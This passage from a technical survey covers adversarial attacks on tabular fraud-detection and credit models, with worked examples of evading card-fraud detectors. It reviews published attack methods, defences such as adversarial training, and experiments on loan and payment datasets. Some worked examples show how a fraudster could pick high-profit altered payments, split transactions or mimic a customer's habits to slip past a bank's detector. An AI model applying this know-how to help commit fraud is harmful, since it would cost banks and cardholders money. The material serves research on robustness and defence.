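The threshold accounts for the whole rise from 0% to 100%. With the custom norm, the Boundary Attack changed 64% fewer checked fields than with the ordinary norm, but the other two attacks changed only 16% fewer. ZOO with the ordinary norm still changed fewer checked fields than the Boundary Attack did with the custom one, so for an attacker worried about investigators, the choice of attack matters more than the choice of norm. No investigator looked at the altered applications, and the list of checked fields was a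 guess.

The dataset also has less of the imbalance that made the threshold necessary. In their 2023 survey of fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues observe that it is much smaller and less imbalanced than most sets of bank transactions. Nearly a third of its applications are "frauds", compared with fewer than one in five hundred payments in the card data.

Cartella and colleagues then tested the whole process on an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. They built a surrogate model, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to get past it, and submitted them to the real system. The real system gave 35 of the 44 (80%) a lower risk score than the original transaction and automatically accepted six (13.6%).

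The drop from 100% to 13.6% could have several causes. In the laboratory, the attacks could query the target model, while in production they had to rely on transfer from the surrogate. The data and target system also differed. With only 44 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% success rate runs from roughly 6% to 27%. Even a 6% success rate would matter to a bank that handles thousands of fraud attempts.

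### Budgets and profits

Kireev and colleagues abandon similarity and ask what each change costs the attacker. In place of a norm bound, their first attacker has a budget ε in money:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x,y)} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ is the set of valid records the attacker can reach, and the cost c is the sum of the costs of the changed fields. The cost of a category swap can depend on the two categories, and raising a number can cost more than lowering it. Early research on machine learning security used costs this way, but researchers largely moved to norms after the discovery of adversarial images.

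A fixed budget still treats a $20 payment and a $2,000 payment alike. The second attacker therefore weighs the cost against the gain g, which for a payment is its amount, and goes ahead only if the profit, which Kireev and colleagues call utility, reaches a minimum m:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x') \ge m$$

If the attacker can't change the gain, this amounts to a separate budget of g(x) − m for each payment.

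The nearest adversarial example may not be the one that earns the fraudster the most. Suppose a detector blocks the €300 payment at the electronics shop but would accept any of the three altered versions below. Changing the device costs the fraudster €0.10, and getting a different type of card costs €20. Distance is the $L_2$ norm, with amounts divided by their standard deviation of €200 and each category change counting as √2.

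| Altered payment | Distance | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €240, nothing else changed | 0.30 | €0 | €240.00 |
| €300, different device | 1.41 | €0.10 | €299.90 |
| €900, different device and card type | 3.61 | €20.10 | €879.90 |

An attack with a norm bound of 0.3 finds only the first version, which is also the cheapest. An attack with a budget of €10 also finds the second. The third is twelve times as far from the original as the first and earns the attacker more than three times as much. A bank that tested its detector only with small perturbations would miss this third version, which would lose it the most money.

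### Searching by cost

To find such examples, Kireev and colleagues treat each valid record as a point in a graph and link any two records that differ in one field. Numeric fields can take only values on a grid. At each step, their algorithm, Universal Greedy, moves from the current record v to the neighbour t with the largest value of

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where f is the model's score for the decision the attacker wants. In other words, it buys the biggest improvement per dollar. Every step lands on a valid record, so fractional categories never arise, and the method works on trees as well as neural networks. It does need the model's score after every trial change, and it can take thousands of queries to produce one example.

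Their fraud experiment used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments. The attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. The attack targeted logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables. Averaged across the three models, its success rate on correctly classified records was 45% with a $10 budget, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. A $10 budget does not cover changing the card type, so each success at that level cost at most $0.30.

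TabNet was the most vulnerable model. Attacks on it succeeded nearly every time when the budget was large enough, with an average profit of about $125. Logistic regression was much harder to fool, but it was also a poor detector, with an accuracy of 62%.

Kireev and colleagues also attacked TabNet with a version of PGD adapted to categorical fields, using weights similar to LowProFool's. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost for every budget they tried. Its examples cost 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones. Across all three models, the average overhead was 80%. Half of the examples were at or near the minimum cost, while a few cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

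### Training against a paying attacker

Adversarial training needs a large supply of adversarial examples, and searching the graph for each would take too long. Kireev and colleagues therefore return to PGD and allow it to produce invalid records. For a category, they charge half the $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute changes) times the price of the cheapest swap. Moving from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) then costs the full price, and moving to (0.97, 0.03, 0) costs 3% of it. A bank can safely train on the second vector even though a fraudster cannot submit it. The set that PGD searches includes every valid record within the budget, so a model that resists everything in the set also resists the valid records.

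A model can be trained against an attacker with a fixed budget or against a profit-seeking one, whose budget grows with the value of the payment. The second approach protects larger payments more, because the bank has more to lose on them.

A model that ignores every field the attacker can change is immune to the attack but less accurate. On IEEE-CIS, ignoring those fields lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, so a defence that scores below 68.5% is not worth having. Training against a $30 attack budget produced a model that scored below this baseline.

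With smaller budgets, fixed-budget training worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. It was less reliable against profit-seeking attackers. On HomeCredit, a set of home-loan applications where the attacker's gain is the size of the loan, it gave little protection, and one setting increased the attacker's profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers gave a better balance of accuracy and protection against them on both datasets, and it also helped against attackers with fixed budgets. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when a defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

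In most of these experiments, the attacker could not change the payment amount. In a further test that allowed this, the defence still reduced the damage, but training for stricter protection no longer gave consistently better results. The test charged the attacker a dollar for every dollar added to the payment, so raising the amount never increased the profit. Someone spending from a stolen card does not pay that charge, so the test is a weak guide to the third payment in the table above.

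The defence also depends on roughly correct prices for the changes an attacker might make. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on these prices, since a model that withstands cheap attacks also withstands more expensive ones. But setting the prices very low lets the attacker afford almost any change, and training against such an attacker reduces the model's accuracy.

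### Whether the attack has to fool a person

Cartella and colleagues want changes that investigators will miss. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues argue that card fraudsters do not need to hide their changes from investigators. Because investigators review only the most suspicious transactions, a payment that passes the automatic checks has already succeeded. On this view, image attacks waste queries when they keep refining an example that the detector already accepts.

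The two positions fit different review processes. Lunghi and colleagues are right where the score alone decides whether a person looks at a payment. High-volume card payments have to work more or less this way because, as Zeng and colleagues note, checking every transaction by hand would cost too much. Cartella and colleagues' own production test supports this. The six transactions that got through bypassed the human check, so how they would have looked to an investigator did not matter.

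Cartella and colleagues are right when a person examines the case before the money moves. A loan officer may read an application that the model has already approved, and could reject it over a false salary. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* cites research with a major bank in which imperceptibility still mattered because staff could stop an attack by checking manually. Payment systems can also include manual review, holding risky transactions for someone to release or block. A fraudster who can't get the score low enough for automatic acceptance then has to get past the reviewer, and so needs to avoid altering the fields the reviewer checks.

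The profit formula can cover both cases, because Kireev and colleagues let the attacker subtract the expected loss from being caught. Suppose the €900 payment in the earlier example goes to an investigator, who stops it with probability q, while the other two versions go straight through. Its expected profit is then 900(1 − q) − 20.10 euros. The fraudster should still prefer the €900 version to the €300 one unless the investigator stops it more than about 64% of the time.

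Some reviews happen after the payment has gone through. Lunghi and colleagues point out in the 2023 survey that investigators may still block a card because of a payment the system allowed. The odd-looking payment still goes through, but the fraudster can lose every later payment on the same card. Looking ordinary therefore matters much more to someone planning twenty small purchases than to someone planning a single large one.

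## Rules that link the fields of a record

An investigator may overlook a false salary, but software can catch a record whose numbers contradict each other. Take a loan of €10,000 at 12% a year over 36 months. If P is the amount, r the monthly rate and n the number of months, the monthly instalment is

$$I = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

which comes to €332.14. Suppose an attack on a credit model lowers the rate to 11% and leaves the other fields alone. The instalment should now be €327.39. A lender that recalculates it will find a gap of €4.75 and know that something is wrong with the record.

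Image attacks are almost certain to leave such a gap, because they change the rate and the instalment independently. Rounding doesn't help, because each number is plausible on its own. The corrections by Cartella and colleagues have the same limitation. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists their method among those that handle categories and whole numbers but not relations between fields.

### Fixed fields, permitted values and relations

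Domain constraints, the rules that every valid record satisfies, cover three things:

| What the rule limits | Examples for a loan |
|---|---|
| Which fields can change | an applicant can ask for less money but can't erase a past default |
| Which values a field may take | the rate is positive; the number of open accounts is whole |
| Which relations must hold | the instalment formula; open accounts cannot exceed total accounts |

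An attack can satisfy the first two kinds one field at a time, by setting the gradient to zero for fields that can't change and clipping or rounding the others. Relations are harder because the right value for one field depends on the rest. Fixing some fields can simplify them. If the lender sets the rate and the term, the instalment is 0.0332 times the amount, so the valid records lie on a straight line. If the attacker can also change the rate, they lie on a curved surface, and finding the nearest point on it is harder.

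*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) introduced a small formal language for writing relations between fields in a uniform way. It has the four arithmetic operations, comparisons, "and", "or" and lists of permitted values. A rule can also refer to a field's original value, for instance to forbid lowering it. A lender with two loan terms could write the instalment rule as "the term is 36 and the 36-month formula holds, or the term is 60 and the 60-month formula holds". Someone still has to write such rules for each new kind of data, as Maxime Cordy, who worked on the language, points out in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022).

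Much of the testing uses LCLD, a dataset of about 1.2 million loans from the American company Lending Club, in which the model predicts whether a borrower will repay. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts ten relations in it, three linear and seven non-linear, but its description of the data doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether the instalment formula is one. An earlier study by the same group, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), gives the rule about open and total accounts as an example. Another rule in that study consists of two inequalities joined by "and", which could express the instalment formula with an allowance for rounding to the nearest cent, but could also express many other rules.

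Computing features from past payments creates further relations, which the next section covers.

### Updating linked fields together

FENCE, by Chernikova and Oprea, keeps the record valid at every step. The attacker needs the model's gradient. Beforehand, the attacker must also sort linked fields into families, choose a representative field for each family, and write a function that updates the other fields to match it.

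At each step, FENCE finds the changeable field with the largest gradient. If that field has no links, the attack changes it much as PGD would. If it belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative field and then updates the others. If the rate is the representative, changing it to 11% would also set the instalment to €327.39 in the same step. If the new record is too far from the original, FENCE keeps halving the change until the record is within the limit.

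The ready-made building blocks cover ratios that must stay within an interval, averages that must lie between a minimum and a maximum, weighted sums that must stay constant, and fields that equal one value divided by another. Chernikova and Oprea illustrate a constant sum with four features that must add up to 1, such as 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34. Raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 brings the total to 1.36, which no raw data could produce.

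FENCE outputs a valid record and then converts it back into raw data. Chernikova and Oprea tested it on detectors of malicious network traffic and malicious web domains, not on credit or payments. In the traffic task, adding 12 network connections was enough to change the detector's label from malicious to benign.

The guarantee of validity covers only the rules that the attacker has prepared. FENCE also chooses its step from the gradient of individual fields, although changing the rate changes the instalment too. The full effect on the loss L is

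$$\frac{dL}{dr} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{dI}{dr}$$

and if the two terms have opposite signs, updating the instalment can cancel what the attack gained by changing the rate. FENCE can't attack decision trees directly either, because they have no useful gradient.

### Rules as penalties

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which *A Unified Framework* also introduced, lets the attack break rules along the way but charges for it. The attacker supplies the list of rules and needs the model's gradient. CPGD turns each rule ω into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

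| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a equals b | \|a − b\| |
| a is in a list | distance to the nearest value in the list |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of the two penalties |

A borrower with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total would incur a penalty of 2. The altered loan, with its 11% rate and old instalment, would incur a penalty of 4.75. CPGD then runs PGD on the loss minus the penalties:

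$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) - \sum_{\omega} \text{penalty}(x', \omega)$$

CPGD produces a single altered record, which may still break some rules because the attack can accept a small violation in return for a large gain in the loss. The penalty can also work against the attack. Lowering the instalment would close the €4.75 gap, but so would raising the rate back to 12%, which undoes the attack. Equalities are especially hard to satisfy because a step of fixed size tends to jump over the one value that satisfies them.

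MOEVA, from the same paper, replaces the gradient with an evolutionary search. It maintains a population of altered records, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and chooses which to keep by three criteria: how badly they break the rules, how much probability the model assigns to the correct class, and how far they are from the original. It treats these as separate goals, so a valid record that doesn't yet fool the model can survive alongside an invalid one that does, and their offspring may be valid and also fool the model.

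Because MOEVA uses only the model's probabilities, it also works on decision trees. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* reports success rates of up to 100% with its methods, on data where earlier attacks did not produce a single valid example. However, with the usual 100 generations of 100 offspring, MOEVA calls the model 10,000 times.

Random mutation also rarely hits an exact value. When Simonetto and colleagues checked nine LCLD rules separately, MOEVA's records satisfied two of the equalities only 31.7% and 8.2% of the time. Those rates are hard to reconcile with MOEVA's high success rate in the same study, which counted only valid records. The low rates may cover the whole final population, where one good candidate is enough for the attack to succeed, or records that the attack had not yet repaired.

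### Repairing each step

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduced a stronger gradient method, CAPGD, which begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It carries some of each step's direction into the next, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it recalculates any field that a rule sets equal to a formula. If the rate has moved to 11%, CAPGD sets the instalment to €327.39, as FENCE would.

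The combined method, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of five neural networks on high-risk LCLD loans. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and an invalid record counts as a failed attack.

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
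| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

CPGD had no effect here, while CAPGD defeated RLN almost completely in about one second, compared with 50 seconds for MOEVA on the same model. MOEVA did far better than CAPGD on TabTransformer but far worse on VIME. A graph search related to the one by Kireev and colleagues ignores relations between fields but still cut robust accuracy to between 38.9% and 61.1%, presumably because it often changed fields that no relation involved.

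On the loan data, removing the repair step raised TabNet's robust accuracy under CAPGD from 6.3% to 30.4%, and VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%. On the other three datasets, removing it made almost no difference. The paper's example rules for those datasets are mostly inequalities and if-then conditions, which the repair step cannot fix. Simonetto and colleagues describe repairing inequalities, and equalities with several fields on each side, as an open problem. A repaired record can also end up outside the distance limit or lose its effect on the model, so the attack has to check it again.

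One of those other datasets contains botnet traffic and has 360 linear rules. Neither CPGD nor CAPGD succeeded against any of the five models on it. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero, and did the same to RLN and VIME when run for 1,000 generations instead of 100. TabTransformer and STG withstood the attack, but the results for RLN and VIME show that a failed search does not prove a model is robust.

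The numbers also depend heavily on implementation. In the 2023 study, CPGD cut RLN's robust accuracy on LCLD to 1.9%, and CAPGD cut it to 26.5%. In the 2024 paper, CPGD cut it only to 68.3%, and CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. The most likely reason is that the 2023 version of CPGD repaired records after every step, whereas the 2024 paper criticises CPGD for not checking the rules between steps. If so, CPGD's poor result in the table is evidence only against using penalties without repair.

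### Mining the rules from data

The methods so far need an expert to supply the relations. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from a sample of records with a database technique. It looks for denial constraints, which list conditions that must not all hold for the same pair of records. For example, one constraint might be that two loans with the same amount, rate and term cannot have different instalments. Another might be that if two loans have the same amount and term, the one with the lower rate cannot have the higher instalment.

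CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training records break it, because real data contain errors and one bad row would otherwise eliminate a useful rule. Comparing each altered record with the whole training set would take too long, so CaFA keeps only the highest-ranked rules and a limited number of comparison records for each.

The next stage, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables. It scales each numeric step to the column's range and rounds the values in integer columns at each step. For categories, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total, which avoids the rounding problem with one-hot columns described earlier. An extension runs TabPGD repeatedly and freezes the least useful field after each run, to change as few fields as possible.

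TabPGD's output can still break the mined relations, so CaFA passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver may change at most half of the fields. CaFA uses binary search to find the fewest fields the solver must be allowed to change, because every further change risks undoing the misclassification. If the solver finds a solution, the output satisfies all the rules that CaFA kept, but it may no longer fool the model. The method also needs a neural network whose gradient the attacker can compute.

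Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on data about phishing sites, bank marketing and personal income, and it produced valid adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks did. They also challenge a previous claim that data rules make models robust, arguing that some of the apparent protection came from weak attacks. Under the same older type of mined rule, earlier attacks succeeded at most 60.0% of the time, while TabPGD reached 87.6%. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) later used CaFA on the same three datasets to test another family of models.

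### Refinement with a diffusion model

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, 2025) use a diffusion model to move invalid records back towards valid ones. Such a model is trained on real records with random noise added, and learns to estimate the noise and remove it step by step. Their method, CARDIFF, takes several PGD steps, then several diffusion steps to make the record look more like real data, and repeats the cycle.

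Each diffusion step also includes a correction for the rules. If $c_r(x)$ is the violation of rule r, CARDIFF measures the total as

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{6} c_r(x)^2$$

and moves the record in the direction that reduces Φ fastest. The size of the move depends mainly on how far the record is from the diffusion model's estimate of a clean version, and on whether the correction points the same way.

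They compared four attacks on a version of LCLD from the benchmark TabularBench:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Rule violation (Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CPGD's penalties halved PGD's violation but made the attack slightly weaker. CARDIFF fooled the model more often than PGD did, with about a sixteenth of the violation. CAPGD was the strongest attack but broke the rules by far the most, which is odd because it repairs equalities after every step. A difference in scaling or in how the two groups wrote the rules might explain this.

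The robust accuracies are not comparable with those in the earlier table. Dogoulis and colleagues probably counted every record that fooled the model, because plain PGD could hardly have succeeded so often if invalid records had counted as failures. A low average violation also does not mean that the records are valid. If the instalment rule were the only one broken and Φ were in squared euros, a value of 1.8 would mean an instalment about €1.36 off. A lender's check would catch that as easily as the original €4.75.

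CARDIFF also requires rules with a usable gradient, so it can't handle if-then conditions or lists of categories unless someone replaces them with smooth approximations. If PGD has moved the record too far from real data, the diffusion steps may produce a record that still breaks the rules.

### Missing rules and false rules

A missing rule makes an attack look stronger than it is. A tester who checks only that open accounts do not exceed total accounts would count the loan with the 11% rate and the old instalment as a successful attack. A false rule makes an attack look weaker than it is. In LCLD, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* limits each field to the range seen in the training data. If the largest training loan was €40,000, the attack cannot try €45,000 even if the lender would accept such an application, so the test would treat the model as robust to that amount without having tried it.

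Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both errors. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy the mined rules, so false rules lower it. Soundness is the share of corrupted records that the mined rules reject, so missing rules lower it. To create the corrupted records, they write some rules by hand and alter genuine records to break one rule at a time. Either score is easy to maximise alone, by accepting every record for completeness or rejecting every record for soundness.

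The mined loan rules would have both problems. Suppose the comparison records include €10,000 loans over 36 months at 10.5% and 11.5%, with instalments of €325.02 and €329.76. The rule about lower rates would then expose the altered loan, because its instalment of €332.14 is higher than that of the 11.5% loan. But the rule would allow any instalment between €325.02 and €329.76 at 11%, although only €327.39 is correct. The exceptions each rule tolerates can also accumulate, so ten rules that each exclude 1% of genuine records could together exclude as many as 10%.

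Even hand-written rules vary between studies of the same data. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts ten relations in LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues report results for nine, and Dogoulis and colleagues use six. An attack that satisfies six rules might break some in a list of ten, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were applied.

Leaving these rules out of an attack appears to do less harm when a defender uses the attack for training. Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial training with examples that ignored the relations was enough to protect most of their models against valid attacks. This probably worked for the same reason that Kireev and colleagues could train on fractional categories. The 2024 results varied more between models. On LCLD, this training raised RLN's robust accuracy under CAA from 0% to 63.0%, but VIME's reached only 10.4%, and TabNet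 stopped recognising any high-risk loans.

A defender can also add rules to make valid adversarial examples harder to find. *A Unified Framework* proposes such engineered constraints and reports that they protect as well as adversarial training does. The protection may depend on attackers not knowing the new rules, since CAPGD can adjust a record to satisfy a simple formula once the attacker knows the formula.

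When Simonetto and colleagues tested surrogate attacks, knowing the rules mattered more than having the training data. Attackers who knew the rules could fool the normally trained loan models using only separate data of the same kind, while those who didn't failed completely, even with the target's own training set. This is partly because the scoring counted every invalid record as a failure.

A real applicant enters an amount and a term, and the lender's software calculates the instalment, so the application cannot break the formula. But the model may receive a different row from the one the attacker planned. An attacker who lowers the amount to €9,000 but leaves the instalment at €332.14 when testing on a surrogate will get a score for a record that cannot exist. The lender's model will receive the recalculated instalment of €298.93 and may reach a different decision.

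## Features computed from past transactions

A bank's software recalculates many of its fraud model's inputs for every payment. These inputs depend on earlier payments that aren't in the current payment's record, whereas a loan instalment can be calculated from other fields in the loan's record.

Suppose a card has payments of €20, €30 and €40 in the last day. For each new payment, the model receives the amount, followed by the count, sum and mean of the day's payments including the new one. A new payment of a euros gives

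$$x(a) = \left(a,\; 4,\; 90+a,\; \tfrac{90+a}{4}\right)$$

The payer chooses one number, and the other features follow from it. As a changes, all the reachable vectors lie on a single line.

Suppose the detector blocks a payment of €150, whose features are (150, 4, 240, 60). An image attack such as PGD might lower only the sum to evade the detector, returning (150, 4, 200, 60). No payment can produce this vector, because a payment of €150 brings the sum to 240. A sum of 200 requires a payment of €110, which gives (110, 4, 200, 50).

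Repairing the relations between fields doesn't solve the problem. CAPGD could recalculate the mean as the sum divided by the count, which gives (150, 4, 200, 50). That row is consistent, but it requires earlier payments of €50, and this card's earlier payments add up to €90. Because that total appears nowhere in the row, a tester who checks only the row would count it as a successful attack. The linked updates that Chernikova and Oprea use in FENCE could keep the sum correct, but the attacker would have to supply the right earlier total for every card.

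### When the gradient points the wrong way

Let f be the model's fraud score, which the attacker wants to lower. As with a loan's rate and instalment, the full effect of a larger payment includes its effect on the linked features:

$$\frac{df}{da} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{amount}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{sum}} + \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\text{mean}}$$

The count drops out because it stays at 4. Suppose the three slopes on the right are −0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 per euro. (A model could learn a negative slope for the amount if many frauds in its training data were tiny payments to test a stolen card.)

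FGSM changes each feature according to its own slope, so it raises the amount and lowers the sum and the mean. With a step of €10 in each, the predicted fall in the score is 0.09. But a payment that is €10 larger also raises the sum by €10 and the mean by €2.50. The total slope is −0.002 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.002 per euro, so the score rises by 0.02. The fraudster would have to pay less to lower the score, even though the slope for the amount alone is negative. A €10 reduction lowers the score by only 0.02, less than a quarter of the predicted fall.

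An attacker who knows the bank's formulas can avoid this mistake by passing the gradient back through them to the raw payment. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (a 2026 paper on equipment for particle accelerators) recommends the same remedy for sensor signals. Standard attack software changes the signal after normalisation and padding, and correcting the result afterwards can undo the attack. The paper's method changes the original signal instead and passes gradients through both steps.

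This works only partly for payments. Sums and means change smoothly with the amount, but counts and yes-or-no features, such as whether this is the first payment to a recipient, are discrete. Changing a payment's time also changes which earlier payments fall within the last day, so the features can jump.

### How one payment affects the next

An attack on one photograph leaves the next photograph unchanged. On a card, an accepted payment of a euros becomes part of the history for the next payment, b:

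$$x(b) = \left(b,\; 5,\; 90+a+b,\; \tfrac{90+a+b}{5}\right)$$

If the fraudster splits the €150 into two payments of €75, the first has features (75, 4, 165, 41.25) and the second (75, 5, 240, 48). The second has the same sum as the blocked payment and a higher count. Whether it looks less suspicious depends on how the model weighs the smaller amount against the higher count.

An earlier fraud can also make a later one look more ordinary. Some detectors measure how far a payment is from the customer's average. The average on this card starts at €30, so a €150 payment is €120 above it. If that payment goes through, the average rises to €60, and a second €150 payment is only €90 above it.

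The cardholder's own purchases also change the features, so a fraudster who doesn't know about a recent purchase will miscalculate them. Other features depend on other people's payments, which a fraudster can't see at all. A later section covers those features.

### From a feature vector back to a payment

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs or payments. The feature space contains the vectors a model can take as input. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector φ(z). An image attack finds a vector x′ that fools the model, but a real attacker needs an object z′ for which φ(z′) = x′. Finding z′ is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

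The earlier payments usually can't be recovered from the features. Three payments of €30 have the same count, sum and mean as payments of €20, €30 and €40. The vector (150, 4, 200, 60) matches no set of payments, because four payments totalling €200 have a mean of €50, not €60.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if some permitted vector fools the model, and that one does exist if the attacker can also turn every permitted vector into a real object. Images meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but the card in the example doesn't, because most vectors do not lie on its line.

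The first condition is also why Kireev and colleagues could train on invalid records. A detector that resists every permitted vector also resists the ones that real payments produce. But if a vector does fool the detector, there may be no payment that produces it.

An attacker might settle for the payment whose features are closest to the target vector. For (150, 4, 200, 60), that is a payment of about €130.61, with a sum of €220.61 and a mean of €55.15. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted differences side-effect features. Here, the amount is €19.39 below the target and the sum is €20.61 above it. With the slopes from the earlier example, the target vector would lower the fraud score by 0.12, but the real payment lowers it by only 0.039, so an attack that aimed to get just below the detector's threshold would fail.

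Side effects can also help an attack that ends near the decision boundary, and the attacker often can't tell in advance whether they will help or hurt. But if the attack has already found the permitted vector that fools the model most strongly, turning that vector into a real object can't strengthen the attack.

Attackers in some fields can get past this obstacle. Pierazzi and colleagues altered malicious Android apps by adding working code from harmless ones. They had full knowledge of the detector and evaded both the original and a hardened version, usually within a few minutes per app. *PAD*, a 2023 paper on malware detection, reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not noticeably weaken the attacks.

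Network traffic appears to be harder to attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the inverse problem usually prevents attackers from using gradient attacks directly. It also criticises existing studies of attacks on real traffic for not checking whether the altered traffic still does harm.

The malware results are weak evidence about payments. An attacker can add harmless code to an app without interfering with the malicious part, but each payment a fraudster adds moves money, becomes part of the card's history, and is itself checked by the detector. The fraudster also can't delete earlier payments.

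### Free features and frozen features

Some researchers freeze the features that an attacker can't edit. Zeng and colleagues tested this by running a version of CAPGD against a neural network on the IEEE-CIS payments. When the attack could change every feature but had to keep the categories valid, it found an average of 93.7 valid adversarial examples in a test set of roughly 11,800 payments. The average fell to 4.3 when the attack could change only the features that the researchers judged to be under the attacker's control.

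The model apparently got much of its information from features the attacker could not edit. On the LCLD loans, freezing such features did not protect the model, and the number of valid examples rose from 2,071 to 2,832. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the attacker can change the features a model relies on.

But freezing an aggregated feature can be as unrealistic as letting the attack change it freely. Suppose the attack lowers the €150 payment to €110 and leaves the frozen features alone. The result is (110, 4, 240, 60), but the bank's software would compute (110, 4, 200, 50). The frozen version leaves out the lower sum, which might have got the payment accepted. The drop from 93.7 to 4.3 therefore shows how much an attack depends on editing features directly, but the 4.3 may underestimate what a fraudster could do by changing them through payments.

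### Imitating a customer's habits

A fraudster can avoid the inverse problem by starting with possible payments and calculating their features the way the bank does. Many detectors flag departures from a customer's habits, so the fraudster can imitate those habits, which researchers call a mimicry attack.

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, tested such an attack on Banksealer, their own system, which ranks payments for investigators. One of its profiles describes a customer's usual payments. The risk score multiplies the amount by a measure of how unusual the payment is for that customer. Another profile tracks totals and counts over time and flags any that exceed the customer's mean by more than one standard deviation.

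The simulated attacker chooses a set M of payments t by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{M} \sum_{t \in M} \text{amount}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{risk}(t) \le r, \quad \text{totals and counts} \le \mu + \sigma$$

Here r is the highest risk score the attacker will accept. The attacker has to know how Banksealer works and have enough of the customer's history to estimate the profiles.

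The experiment used transfers from a large Italian bank. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers created some with help from the bank's staff. Investigators could review between 1% and 5% of transactions. Among customers with enough history, the top 1% of Banksealer's ranking contained 81% of a mixture of ordinary frauds but only about 20% of the mimicry frauds.

The top 5% of transactions contained all of the mimicry frauds on these customers, but only 5% to 8% of the transactions in that group were fraudulent. When the test included customers with little history, investigators had to review the top 11% to find every fraud. The profile of totals and counts could hardly distinguish the frauds from genuine payments because the attacker had designed the fraudulent payments to stay below its limits.

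These catch rates may overstate how well the bank would detect fraud. The attacker aimed for risk scores in the lower half or lower three-quarters of the ranking, yet every fraud on a customer with enough history ranked in the top 5%. The attacker's estimates of the scores must have been far too low, and better estimates would presumably have hidden more frauds.

### Trying payments on a surrogate

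The mimicry attack requires a formula for the bank's score. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues replace the formula with a surrogate detector, so the method can also target neural networks and tree ensembles.

In the simulation, the attacker computes features from a possible transfer and the customer's earlier payments, then gives them to the surrogate. The attacker drops the transfer if the surrogate classifies it as fraud and otherwise submits it to the bank. The attacker controls only the amount and the time. The study fixes the amounts in advance and chooses the times based on the customer's past activity.

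The simulated attacks used different levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Black-box | an older set of the bank's transactions and a month of the customer's history |
| Black-box with data | the data that the bank used to train its detector |
| Grey-box | the black-box attacker's data, plus the way the bank computes its features |
| White-box | the bank's complete detector |

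The surrogate was a random forest in every case except the white-box one. The two datasets, from 2012–13 and 2014–15, together contain about a million real transactions. Both came from the same banking group, which had already removed any frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones designed with banking experts. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores.

In the first of three scenarios, the attacker wanted to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers' accounts. The table shows the evasion rates and the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed on validation data.

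| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Black-box | Black-box with data | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 57% | 65% | 100% |
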